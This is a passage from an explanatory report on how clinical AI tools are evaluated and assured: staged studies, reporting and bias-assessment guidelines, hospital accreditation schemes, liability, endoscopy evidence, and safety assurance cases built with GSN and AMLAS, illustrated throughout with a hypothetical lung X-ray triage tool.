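In *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI*, Morley, Morton and colleagues (2021) recommend that developers test first on data held back from training, then on at least one outside dataset, from another hospital or from a different period at the same one. Retrospective testing of this kind is the cheapest type of study, and the only one in which the company could easily assemble images of several hundred cancers. But stored images can be tidier than those a hospital produces every day, because somebody has usually selected them.

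In a silent trial, the software scores X-rays as they arrive, but the staff treating the patients do not see the scores, so a wrong score can't affect anyone's care. Researchers can find faults that tests on stored images miss, such as a scanner whose files the software cannot read, or scores that arrive after the radiologist has finished.

A short silent trial is a good way to check a tool's installation, but it includes too few patients with cancer to measure sensitivity precisely. Suppose one hospital runs a silent trial on 2,500 X-rays over three months. If the tool performs as expected, it will flag about 262 of them, or roughly three a day. A count nearer 500 would suggest a problem with the local images. Only about 15 of the 2,500 patients will have lung cancer, so if the tool flags 14 of those 15, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 70% to 99%.

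In an early live study, a few radiologists use the tool on real patients. Researchers record how often the radiologists follow its flags, why they sometimes disagree, and whether patients without a flag wait longer. The company can still change the software, provided the researchers report each change. The researchers don't need a comparison group, because a study this small could rarely measure a benefit even with one.

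In LungIMPACT, prioritisation saved 13 hours on reports, only about 1% of the typical wait for a diagnosis. An early live study that followed patients as far as their CT scans might have shown the team what to expect. Saini and colleagues would raise the issue even earlier, by having developers set out how the model's output is supposed to benefit patients before tuning begins.

Hospitals that choose to adopt a tool differ from those that don't, and waiting times change for many reasons. Random allocation makes it much less likely that these factors explain a trial's result. Randomised trials have to be large when the disease is rare. At a rate of 0.6%, LungIMPACT's 93,326 X-rays would have included only about 560 lung cancers, and the comparison of times to diagnosis depends on those patients.

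Many products are never tested prospectively in clinical care. Saini and colleagues give the example of software that outlines brain tumours on scans. Reviews found that these models were highly accurate, but researchers often reused the same public datasets and rarely ran prospective tests.

### What researchers have to report

TRIPOD+AI is for studies that develop or test a prediction model, which estimates the chance that a patient has a condition or will develop one. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out 27 items that apply to both machine learning and older statistical methods. Researchers should report accuracy in important subgroups, describe any steps they took to make the model fair, and give enough detail for outsiders to test it. Collins and colleagues also write that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model", and prefer to say that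 researchers have evaluated one. The wording is a useful warning to buyers because results can vary a lot between hospitals.

STARD-AI covers studies that compare a diagnostic test with the best available evidence of who has the disease. The company would use TRIPOD+AI for a paper on how it built the model and STARD-AI for a paper reporting the two 90% figures. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) added or modified 18 items in an older checklist. Researchers now have to describe who labelled the images, how experienced those people were, and which devices produced the images.

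Another item on the STARD-AI checklist is whether the disease is as common in the test data as among the intended patients. For example, nine in ten of the X-rays a tool flags might be true positives when half the test images show cancer, but only about one in 19 among patients referred by family doctors, where cancer is much rarer.

DECIDE-AI, published in 2022, has 17 AI-specific items and ten general ones. Unlike the others, it treats users as study participants alongside the patients. For the X-ray tool, researchers would report how they recruited and trained the radiologists, how often the radiologists agreed with the software, and whether they got better at using it. They would also list errors and any harm.

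SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI are companion guidelines for clinical trials of AI. *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* sets out SPIRIT-AI's 15 items for the protocol, the plan that researchers write before a trial. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) sets out CONSORT-AI's 14 matching items for the final report. By comparing a trial's protocol with its final report, a reader can notice if researchers planned to measure the time to diagnosis but gave only the time to a radiology report.

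Several of the paired items deal with matters that a drug trial would not have to cover:

- which version of the algorithm the trial used;
- which images were good enough to include, separately from which patients were eligible;
- how the software's output affected clinical decisions;
- what errors the software made, or why nobody analysed them.

*Reporting guidelines for clinical trials of artificial intelligence interventions* explains that the item on image quality helps readers to tell a tool that works only in ideal conditions from a more robust one. If the X-ray trial's investigators left out blurred images without reporting it, a hospital with old scanners would expect too much of the tool. Journal editors told Liu and colleagues that authors often omit such details from the papers they submit.

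### How panels vote on a checklist

Most of these guidelines were developed through a Delphi process, in which experts vote over several rounds and usually see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The experts vote separately, so nobody has to disagree with a senior colleague in public.

Collins and colleagues started with 65 possible items, many from earlier guidelines. They invited 292 people, and the 170 who responded rated each item from "can be omitted" to "essential for inclusion". Items that at least 70% considered desirable or essential went through to the second round, and the organisers dropped, merged or reworded the rest. Two hundred people took part in the second round. A smaller group then met online to discuss and vote on 17 items that were new, reworded or still in doubt.

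Some decisions were close. The item on involving patients and the public in research got 69% in the second round, just under the threshold, but the organisers kept it for discussion and it is in the final checklist. In CONSORT-AI, which had a threshold of 80%, the item on poor-quality or missing input data first got 77%, then 97% after the group reworded it.

A Delphi process is a sensible way to find out what informed readers want to see in a paper, but it does not show that including those items leads to better studies. The outcome also depends on who votes. In TRIPOD+AI's second round, 123 of the 200 participants came from Europe and one from Africa. The CONSORT-AI group also had few examples to learn from, since only seven of the 316 AI trials on the main US register in 2019 had published results.

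Voting on what to include in a guideline tends to favour what people already agree on. The DECIDE-AI panel discussed but left out interpretability (whether users can understand why the software gave its answer) and users' trust in the software, because researchers had no generally accepted way to measure them. It regarded both as important subjects for further work.

### A complete report of a poor study

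A reporting guideline cannot improve the study itself. Collins and colleagues state that TRIPOD+AI is not a tool for appraising quality. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) measures how fully authors have followed it, so a high score does not show that a study is of high quality. Researchers can satisfy some items by reporting that they did not do the work. For example, a team following DECIDE-AI that did not study how users' performance changed with experience can state this and explain why.

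Suppose the X-ray company tests its tool on 40 cancers from one hospital, tries several thresholds on those same images and publishes the best result. If it discloses all of this, the report could be complete, but the 90% sensitivity would probably still be an overestimate, and the disclosure would help only readers who know what to look for.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) gives readers 16 questions for judging how well a prediction model was developed and 18 for judging the risk of bias in its evaluation. Risk of bias here means the potential for a study's estimate of the model's performance to be systematically too high or too low. Both sets of questions cover the participants and data sources, the predictors (the information the model uses), the outcome and the analysis.

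*Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*, a review that used PROBAST+AI, describes how assessors turn answers into ratings. They answer each question on a scale from yes to no, or record that the study gives no information. They then rate each of the four areas as low, high or unclear, and a single high rating makes the overall rating high. The X-ray company's choice of threshold would probably give its analysis, and therefore its whole evaluation, a high rating.

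This is strict but reasonable, because good images can't make up for a threshold chosen after seeing the answers. But the rating does not show how large the error is, so a hospital could not use it to correct the 90%. A low risk of bias also doesn't mean the tool performs well, since a sound study may well find a sensitivity of 60%. PROBAST+AI is for prediction models, so it would not help anyone judge the design of a trial like LungIMPACT.

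### Additions for language models

Researchers can usually assume that the X-ray tool will give the same image the same score twice, but a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can give different answers to the same question. Its training data also contains so much public text that it may include the test questions. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, a paper on radiology research, argues that the earlier AI guidelines do not fully reflect these differences.

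*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) extends TRIPOD+AI to studies that develop, tune, prompt or evaluate these models. Its checklist has 19 main items, of which 14 apply to every study and the rest depend on the study's design and task.

A separate guideline called CHART covers studies of health advice from chatbots. Researchers who follow it identify the exact model, explain how they wrote their questions, keep the replies and report any that could cause harm. Recording the model is important because a company can change the model behind a chatbot without changing the product's name, a reason given in *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, which tested answers to parents' questions about vitamin D. In *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of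 large language model chatbot responses*, a study of advice on vegetarian and vegan diets, the researchers followed CHART and also recorded when and where they asked their questions.

Both studies compared written answers with the answers experts would expect, so they resemble the retrospective test of the X-ray tool. Researchers can follow CHART fully without measuring what happens to people who take the advice.

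### FUTURE-AI: advice on building as well as reporting

A developer who first reads CONSORT-AI when writing up a trial may discover too late that nobody recorded how staff dealt with blurred images. Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues (2023) argue in *FUTURE-AI* that reporting guidelines leave a gap because they do not tell developers how to build or deploy a tool. FUTURE-AI has 30 recommendations, covering design through to monitoring in use, grouped under six principles whose initials spell FUTURE. The examples in the table are illustrations for the X-ray tool.

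| Principle | What the X-ray company might do |
|---|---|
| Fairness | Compare sensitivity between men and women and between ethnic groups |
| Universality | Test the tool in hospitals and countries that supplied no training images |
| Traceability | Keep records of the data and every version, and track performance after release |
| Usability | Try out the worklist screen with radiologists before settling the design |
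| Robustness | Check the tool on blurred images and unfamiliar scanners |
| Explainability | Mark the part of the image that led to the flag |

The panel consisted of 117 experts from 50 countries, including AI scientists, clinical researchers, ethicists and social scientists, who worked for two years and went through seven rounds of feedback. It drew on more countries than TRIPOD+AI, which had 27, but expert consensus does not show whether the advice works.

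The DECIDE-AI panel left interpretability out, whereas Lekadir and colleagues made the closely related idea of explainability one of FUTURE-AI's six principles. Both decisions are defensible, because a developer can try to make a tool easier to understand without an agreed way to measure success, while researchers need something definite to report. However, a hospital may struggle to check a developer's claim to have followed the explainability principle.

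### Trials of software that keeps changing

Many developers object that randomised trials are too slow for software. Morley and colleagues explain that researchers have traditionally used these trials to test a single intervention, such as a drug, whereas an AI system may update itself after the trial period. Suppose a trial of the X-ray tool takes three years from planning to publication, and the company releases a new version every year. The tested version would be out of date by the time a hospital read the results. If the company held back its updates until the trial ended, patients might miss out on a better model.

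Some findings do not depend much on the version of the software. Patients in LungIMPACT would still have waited for the same CT scanners if qXR had been more accurate. Good results are less likely to carry over to a new version, because retraining can make a model worse.

Trials can also be quicker than people who raise this objection assume. The LungIMPACT team randomised working days, so it did not have to allocate patients one at a time. If each hospital takes 10,000 suitable X-rays a year, five hospitals would need almost two years to reach LungIMPACT's total, but twenty would need less than six months. The obstacle is then the cost of organising twenty hospitals rather than the trial method.

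In an adaptive trial, researchers can change the design partway through under rules they set in advance. They might test two thresholds, look at the results after 20,000 X-rays and drop the worse one. Or they might let a new version of the AI replace the old one if it passes a test described in the protocol. Each extra look at the data adds another chance of wrongly declaring success, so researchers have to demand stronger evidence each time. If the version changes during the trial, the overall result combines the performance of two products.

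A stepped-wedge trial begins with no hospital using the tool, and the hospitals then adopt it in a random order. With six hospitals, an initial two months without the tool, and one hospital switching every two months, the trial lasts 14 months. Every hospital eventually gets the tool, which should make it easier to recruit those that already want it. But the tool is used mostly late in the trial, so researchers could mistake the effect of a new CT scanner or a software update for the effect of the tool. They can adjust for trends that all the hospitals share, but changes at a single hospital are harder to adjust for.

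Neither design is much help in evaluating a model that learns continuously, because there is no fixed version to test. Liu and colleagues left such systems out of CONSORT-AI in 2020, when they knew of no real examples in healthcare.

Researchers rarely need to repeat the whole sequence for an ordinary update. Saini and colleagues propose returning each major update to the appropriate earlier stage. They prefer randomisation where feasible, but would accept other designs that deal with trends over time, differences between sites and the time staff take to learn the system. If the X-ray company retrains its model for a third make of scanner, a test on stored images and a silent trial at a hospital with that scanner would probably be enough, because radiologists would use the flags as before. If it wants the software to clear normal X-rays without a radiologist, it would need a new trial, even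 a slow one, because patients would lose a human check and a trial of queue order does not test whether that is safe.

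## Assurance by hospitals and professional bodies

The case for assuring clinical AI where people use it starts with the limits of trials and regulation. A trial measures what happened at the hospitals that took part, and a regulator authorises a product for every hospital that might buy it, so a radiology department still has to find out how an X-ray tool behaves with its own scanners, patients and staff. The hospital holds most of the records needed for that, and it can switch the tool off on the day it starts to fail.

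### The same tool with different patients

Suppose a hospital first uses the X-ray tool in a clinic for smokers with worrying symptoms, where 10% of patients have lung cancer. It then extends the tool to a broader group of outpatients, of whom 2% have the disease. The tool's sensitivity and specificity stay at 90%.

| Per 1,000 patients | 10% have lung cancer | 2% have lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
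| Patients with cancer | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 90 | 18 |
| Patients without cancer | 900 | 980 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 50% | About 16% |

Statisticians call the last row the positive predictive value. In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

For the second group, this is 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.098), or about 0.16. Radiologists now see more than five false alarms for every cancer and may start to ignore the alerts, although the software is unchanged and both of the manufacturer's figures are still true. The absence of an alert has become more reassuring, because about 0.2% of patients without one have cancer, compared with 1.2% in the first clinic.

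If the manufacturer allows it, the hospital could raise the threshold. If this raised specificity to 98% and lowered sensitivity to 75%, about 43% of alerts in the second group would be correct, but the tool would miss five of the 20 cancers instead of two. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how long the queue is and how much waiting harms patients, which a regulator can't know for every hospital.

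Anyone who knows the local rate of lung cancer can do the arithmetic on paper, without testing the tool. A better reason for local validation is that sensitivity and specificity can change too, as the breast-screening algorithm's results did between makes of machine. An expert interviewed by Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, calls local validation "nonnegotiable". The expert gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff of possible sepsis, to illustrate that a vendor's good results do not guarantee good results in a hospital's own patients.

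### The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI

The Joint Commission is the oldest and largest healthcare accreditor in the United States. It evaluates more than 23,000 organisations and programmes (Joint Commission, 2025). In September 2025 it published guidance with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems, technology companies and patient groups. The guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, has seven elements and covers administrative software as well as clinical tools. The right-hand column below applies the elements to the X-ray tool.

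| Element | What the hospital might do |
|---|---|
| Policies and governance | Put a named person in charge of the tool and report its results to the board |
| Privacy and transparency | Tell patients that software helps to set the reading order |
| Data security and use | Forbid the vendor to re-identify patients from exported X-rays |
| Quality monitoring | Compare alerts with later diagnoses, and check again after an update |
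| Voluntary, blinded reporting of safety events | Send an account of a serious failure, without names, to an independent safety organisation |
| Risk and bias assessment | Ask which patients the vendor tested, and look for groups in which the tool misses more cancers |
| Education and training | Teach radiologists that an X-ray without an alert may still show cancer |

The advice on buying is that, before signing a contract, the hospital should ask the vendor how it tested the tool for its intended use, how it looked for bias, and whether it will tune or validate the tool on a sample that represents the hospital's patients. The contract talks should also settle who will monitor the tool. After the purchase, the amount of checking depends on how directly the tool affects decisions about patients and what could go wrong. The X-ray tool would therefore need more frequent checks than software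 that schedules appointments.

The guidance sets no minimum accuracy and does not validate any product. Joint Commission and CHAI describe it as an initial, high-level document. On 27 May 2026, CHAI followed it with eight playbooks that set baseline controls, with examples and tools, on subjects such as risk assessment and managing outside suppliers. According to CHAI (2026), more than 150 people working in health AI contributed to the playbooks.

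The Joint Commission launched a voluntary AI certification a few days later. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that any healthcare organisation may apply, even without Joint Commission accreditation. The standards cover governance, data management, risk and bias reduction, monitoring, and transparency and training. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* notes that the certificate applies to the organisation, not to individual AI products.

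The Joint Commission deliberately left the standards flexible. In Healthcare Dive's *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?* (2026), two Joint Commission executives explain that they considered prescribing who should sit on a governance committee, but dropped the idea because the chief operating officer of a small hospital may also mend the boiler. Each organisation also decides which products need review. One of the executives would leave out a washing machine with AI in it but probably include a CT scanner.

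This is sensible for a rural clinic with one AI ultrasound machine, which can't assemble seven specialists to assess it. But it also makes certificates harder to compare. One hospital might count the X-ray tool's alerts each month, while another checks them against cancer diagnoses. Both could have a registry of products, a monitoring policy and trained staff, yet only the second is likely to notice a fall in sensitivity.

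In July 2026 Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey network, announced that it was the first health system to earn the certificate. Its announcement lists the areas that the Joint Commission reviewed, from oversight to staff training, but gives no performance figures for any tool. A rival accreditor, URAC, awarded its first healthcare AI accreditations the following month, as Pennic reported in *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations* (2026).

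Voluntary certification can still put pressure on hospitals that lack it. *AI Governance in Health Care*, by the law firm Baker Donelson, suggests that certification could serve as evidence of responsible practice in litigation, and that organisations without a comparable framework may face closer scrutiny. A court would have to decide what the certificate proves about the tool that harmed the patient.

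### ARCH-AI and HAIRA

The American College of Radiology's ARCH-AI programme, launched in 2024, recognises individual imaging facilities. According to Saini and colleagues, it covers governance, an inventory of AI tools, local testing, fitting the tools into the department's work, and continuing quality assurance. The College also runs Assess-AI, a registry that lets facilities compare their results.

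Because ARCH-AI covers one specialty, its requirements can be more concrete than the Joint Commission's. A radiology department already has a radiologist's report on nearly every image, so it can compare those reports with the software's alerts with little extra work. The comparison would quickly show if a tool had stopped working on one scanner, but the department would need later diagnoses to find cancers that both the software and the radiologist had missed.

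HAIRA, the Healthcare AI governance Readiness Assessment, is a proposed way for organisations to judge their own progress in governing AI. In *Advancing Healthcare AI Governance*, Hussein, Zink and colleagues (2024) reviewed 22 published frameworks and found that they often assumed the resources of a large academic hospital. Ten papers dealt with developing algorithms and only four with evaluating products from outside, although a small hospital that buys all its AI needs guidance on evaluation more than on development.

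Their answer is a scale from Level 1, "Initial / Ad Hoc", which they consider suitable for small practices, to Level 5, "Leading", for major academic centres. An organisation assesses itself in seven areas:

- organisational structure
- formulation of the problem
- evaluation of outside products
- algorithm development
- model evaluation
- deployment
- monitoring

It can then choose a realistic next step in each area. For the X-ray tool, a small hospital might begin by naming someone to receive complaints, and only later run a silent trial of each new version.

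HAIRA is useful for planning, but its levels should not determine the standard of safety patients are owed. A missed lung cancer does the same damage at a small practice as at a teaching hospital. An organisation that can manage only Level 1 should probably limit itself to lower-risk tools or get outside help with higher-risk ones. For the review behind the scale, Hussein and colleagues searched only 26 journals, so they could have missed guidance published elsewhere.

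### Doctors' organisations

Five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand issued a joint statement in 2024 on developing, buying, implementing and monitoring AI. They give purchasers practical advice on ethics and safety, and call for rigorous evaluation of a tool's stability in clinical use, especially if it might work autonomously. On that view, a department would need to keep evaluating the X-ray tool even after a good first month.

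The UK's Royal College of Radiologists (RCR) contributed to the National Commission's work and welcomed the result. In *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* (2026), the College's president singles out the support for monitoring devices in use, which he expects to give doctors the confidence to use them. The College promises to support doctors' training in AI. Training should help radiologists question an alert, but they also need local results to know how often alerts are wrong.

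The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors in the United States, has concentrated on who should answer for harm. In its liability framework, the AMA calls for clear accountability to protect patients and support responsible innovation. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that the framework gives doctors, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses. Under such a clause, a hospital may have to cover the vendor's losses if a patient sues.

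The AMA has an obvious interest in limiting doctors' liability, but the argument does not depend on it. A radiologist can overrule the X-ray tool but can't inspect its training data or tell from one image that its sensitivity has fallen. Saini and colleagues also argue that a clinician's power to override a recommendation is not an adequate safeguard by itself. They recommend hospital oversight boards that include patients' representatives as well as technical and clinical staff. These boards would decide what evidence a tool needs before use and set "stop rules" for withdrawing it.

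Dividing responsibility is harder when two parties contribute to the same failure. Suppose the X-ray company tested its tool on two makes of scanner, the hospital connected a third, and the software accepted the images without a warning. The hospital used an untested scanner, but the company could have built the software to reject unfamiliar images. A general division between "developer" and "deployer" does not settle who is responsible in that case, so the hospital and the company should settle it in their contract.

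The AMA says it has asked the FDA for risk-based oversight of generative AI. In October it also released a governance framework for AI agents, as Vaidya reported in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (2026).

### Endoscopy: a separate judgment of benefit

Gastroenterology has more trials of AI to draw on than most specialties. Computer-aided detection software marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, and the FDA authorised the first such product in 2021. The usual measure of success is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

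Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, describe a pooled analysis of 28 randomised trials with 23,861 participants, in which the software raised the detection rate by about 20% in relative terms. In COLO-DETECT, a trial at 12 NHS hospitals, the rate rose from 48.4% to 56.6%. These results are much stronger than any available for the hypothetical X-ray tool.

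However, doctors using the software also removed more harmless tissue. In a Spanish screening programme, doctors found advanced growths in 34.8% of procedures with the software and 34.6% without it. Baydili and colleagues conclude that there is still little evidence that the software prevents deaths or cancers that appear between colonoscopies.

In its 2025 guideline, the American Gastroenterological Association recommended neither for nor against computer-aided detection. Its panel accepted that the software finds more adenomas but had very low certainty about the effect on cancer and deaths. Finding more small growths also means more people return for follow-up colonoscopies, which carry costs and some risk.

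The guideline does not contradict the FDA's decision. The agency decided whether a company could sell the software for a stated use, whereas the Association considered whether doctors should use it, given the likely effects on patients and the resources it takes. The lack of a recommendation is frustrating for a hospital that has to decide now, but it lets the hospital consider local evidence. An endoscopy unit with a low detection rate might reasonably expect more benefit than one whose doctors already find most adenomas. One trial, GAIN, gave a hint of this in community clinics, although the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

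Unlike most of the organisational schemes, endoscopy societies have also set numerical thresholds. The American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy says that doctors may leave certain tiny polyps in the lower bowel if their method of judging them has a negative predictive value of at least 90%, meaning that at least nine in ten of the polyps they judge not to be adenomas are not adenomas. Its European counterpart also expects AI to meet the performance standards for this strategy before doctors rely on it.

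Whether a product meets even a clear threshold like this can depend on the hospital. Suppose the software has 90% sensitivity for adenomas and 80% specificity. At a hospital where 30 of every 100 tiny polyps are adenomas, it classifies 59 as harmless, 56 of them correctly (95%). At a hospital where 60 of every 100 are adenomas, it classifies 38 as harmless, 32 of them correctly (84%). The software would pass only at the first hospital, so a certificate from the manufacturer could not establish the result for both.

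### Models built inside hospitals

Some hospitals build their own models. Hussein and colleagues report that Duke University's health system had put 52 models through a governance process with checkpoints at several stages of development and use. A home-built model can suit local patients and equipment, and the hospital can correct it without waiting for a vendor.

The legal position in the United States is less clear. Penn LDI reports that most academic centres consider their own systems exempt from FDA oversight because they believe the oversight applies only to firms marketing across state lines. UC San Diego's *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* says that FDA guidance has left confusion about which AI tools are devices. It adds that researchers and AI companies can face more scrutiny than suppliers of electronic health records for models that do the same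 job.

Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA now at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), proposed in 2026 that Congress create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, he wants these models regulated, but not as commercial devices. Three experts whom RAPS interviewed supported the plan. Gottlieb had previously argued, in AEI's *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine*, that treating AI tools inside health records as devices could keep useful ones out of care.

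The case for a middle course is good. A full FDA submission may be out of proportion for a model that one hospital will use and often revise. But local development does not make a model accurate. A hospital that takes 10,000 X-rays a year for family doctors would collect only about 300 cases of lung cancer in five years, and it would have to split them between training and testing. The people who approve the model may also be colleagues of its developers. A separate framework would therefore need some outside review, and a rule for when the hospital gives its model to a neighbouring hospital with different patients.

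Hospital laboratories offer a precedent for assuring clinical AI. Under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), US laboratories must meet quality requirements that depend on the complexity of their tests, and outside bodies inspect them. The College of American Pathologists, which accredits laboratories, expects them to validate or verify new methods, including AI, before using them on patients. It regards FDA review and CLIA oversight as complementary. *Lessons for local oversight of AI in medicine* (Herman and Reece, 2024) proposes a similar system for AI decision support, with roles for both the federal government and hospitals.

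The comparison is useful because under it the hospital would have a duty to test and an outsider would have the power to check. It fits monitoring less well, because a laboratory can run a control sample with a known result every morning, but retesting an old X-ray with a known answer won't show whether patients or scanners have changed. Many hospitals would also have to reorganise. *Artificial Intelligence in Laboratory Medicine* notes that research teams, IT departments or vendors often manage AI tools outside the clinical quality system.

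### Hospitals with few staff and little data

The main objection to local assurance is that many hospitals can't do it. CHCANYS, an association of community health centres in New York State, lists the obstacles as limited IT, small compliance teams, staff turnover and little power to negotiate with vendors. The centres also treat underserved patients who are at higher risk from biased AI, so some of the places with the most reason to test a tool are the least able to do so. Larger organisations also struggle. Duke-Margolis (2024), a health policy institute's study of AI governance in health systems, found that governance was resource-intensive for all of them.

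Money for staff would not solve the shortage of data. A small hospital that takes 2,000 X-rays a year for family doctors will see about 12 lung cancers, too few to confirm the manufacturer's figure of 90%.

One answer is a shared laboratory that tests products for many hospitals. It could employ statisticians that small hospitals could not afford, and run the X-ray tool on images from each member. Testing the tool once on the laboratory's own images would be cheaper, but it would largely repeat a regulator's work and would not show how the tool performs on a member's scanners. A laboratory also could not observe whether radiologists respond to the alerts.

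A network of hospitals could pool its results instead. Twenty hospitals of the same size would see about 240 lung cancers a year. If the tool flagged 216 of these, its sensitivity would probably lie between 86% and 93%. The network should also separate the results by make of scanner, because a good average can hide poor results on one make. If 80 of the cancers were scanned on one make and the tool flagged only 56, its sensitivity on that make would probably lie between 59% and 79%, clearly below the promised 90%.

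Saini and colleagues describe federated evaluation, in which every hospital runs the same analysis on its own data and shares only the combined results, so patients' records would not have to leave the hospital. The hospitals still have to agree on definitions. If one counts a cancer found within three months of the X-ray and another counts one found within a year, their figures will not be comparable.

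Hospitals also want vendors to do more. The Federation of American Hospitals (FAH, 2026) accepts that providers are responsible for the care they give but says developers must answer for harm caused by the tool itself or by flaws in its development. Provider groups have made a similar case to the FDA about generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, 2026). The American Hospital Association (AHA) also wants evaluation concentrated on the highest-risk uses because, it says, staff time and money are scarce.

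Vendors can reasonably supply dashboards, announce each update and test the tool on a sample of local images, because they have the engineers and can spread the cost over many customers. But a vendor has an interest in good results. Twenty hospitals buying together would have more bargaining power than one. They could make local testing a condition of the contract and choose someone other than the vendor to check the results.

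## Safety and ethics assurance cases

A hospital thinking of buying the X-ray tool could have certificates, trial reports and local test results but no explanation of how they fit together. An assurance case is a written argument that connects such evidence to a particular claim, for example that the tool is safe enough to set the reading order at this hospital. When the claim is about safety, engineers call the document a safety case. They write safety cases for nuclear power stations, railways and aircraft, and the clinical safety case reports that NHS standards require come from the same tradition.

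A checklist can confirm that the company tested its tool on images from a second hospital, but readers have to work out for themselves why that test should reassure a third hospital with different scanners. A hospital that buys the tool because it has a certificate is also relying on an argument that nobody has written down. In an assurance case, the writer has to state the reasoning and any assumptions, so critics can challenge them. Kaas and colleagues add that one argument can combine many sources of evidence, and that readers do not need specialist knowledge to follow it. If new evidence undermines one claim, the writer can trace which other claims depended on it.

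### A small argument for the X-ray tool

Safety engineers often present their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard set of diagram symbols. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains the main ones. A "goal" is a claim, a "strategy" is a way of breaking a goal into smaller goals, and a "solution" is the evidence for a goal narrow enough to support directly. The diagram also shows the context in which a goal holds and the assumptions behind it.

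Written as a list instead of a diagram, part of the argument for the X-ray tool might look like this:

- Goal 1: Using the tool to set the reading order at this hospital is acceptably safe.
  - Context: The patients are adults whose family doctors requested the X-ray, the hospital has two makes of scanner, and a radiologist reports every image.
  - Strategy: Deal in turn with each way the tool could harm a patient.
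    - Goal 2: A cancer that the tool fails to flag will not wait dangerously long.
      - Solution: Tests in which the software moved every unread X-ray to the front of the queue after two days.
      - Assumption: Few X-rays wait that long.
    - Goal 3: The tool is accurate enough on both makes of scanner.
      - Solution: Local test results for each make.
    - Goal 4: Radiologists read X-rays without a flag as carefully as before.
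      - No solution yet.

The assumption under Goal 2 may well be false. In LungIMPACT, half of all X-rays waited more than 47 hours for a report on days without prioritisation. At a hospital with a similar backlog, nearly half the X-rays could reach the two-day limit, so an X-ray with a missed cancer would still have many others ahead of it. A checklist that covered only whether the software had a waiting limit would not reveal this problem.

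Goal 4 has no evidence. GSN has a symbol for an unfinished branch, so anyone who reads the diagram can see the gap.

Now suppose new results show that the tool flagged only 56 of 80 cancers on one make of scanner, so Goal 3 fails. The hospital could stop using the tool on that scanner and narrow the context in the assurance case to exclude it. If the company retrained the model instead, the hospital would need new accuracy results for both makes, though the tests of the two-day limit could still be valid.

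### The six stages of AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, sets out a method for deciding what to argue about a machine learning model, which GSN does not specify because it is only a notation. A development team works through six stages while it builds the model. In each stage it also fills in a GSN template, and the completed templates together form the model's safety case.

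| Stage | What the X-ray company would do | What it would produce, besides its part of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Work out which of the department's safety requirements depend on the model | A description of the model's role and setting, and its share of the safety requirements |
| 2. Requirements | Turn that share into targets for accuracy, and for coping with variations such as blurred images | Measurable safety requirements, and evidence that they are the right ones |
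| 3. Data management | Collect images that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Separate data for development, internal testing and verification, with a log of how the company obtained them |
| 4. Model learning | Train several models and choose one | The model, its internal test results and a log of design decisions |
| 5. Verification | Test the model, independently of its developers, on images it has not met | Verification results, and a justification of the test images |
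| 6. Deployment | Connect the model to the hospital's systems, test it there and plan the monitoring | A log of assumptions about equipment and setting, and the results of the integration tests |

The second stage is probably the hardest to do well in medicine. Paterson and colleagues illustrate it with a self-driving car that must obey stop signs. They use the car's speed, brakes and video frame rate to derive a requirement that the software detect a stop sign in 95% of frames taken within 80 metres of it. The X-ray company would have to turn "no patient should come to serious harm by waiting" into a minimum sensitivity, but it has no equivalent of a braking distance to calculate from, because nobody knows precisely how much harm each extra day of waiting does.

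In the fifth stage, testers deliberately include many realistic but difficult cases. For the X-ray tool, these might be blurred images and lungs with old scars. The sensitivity measured this way would probably be lower than a hospital should expect in ordinary use, so the company should not quote it as a clinical estimate.

Paterson and colleagues describe two medical applications. One was the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis. Doctors, developers and safety engineers had to work out together what counted as unsafe treatment. The other was a system that supports the diagnosis of prostate cancer. During deployment, a hazard emerged that the team had not identified at the design stage. The software could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of it on the map of the tissue. The team then reassessed its original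 hazard analysis, which a one-off checklist would not have prompted it to do.

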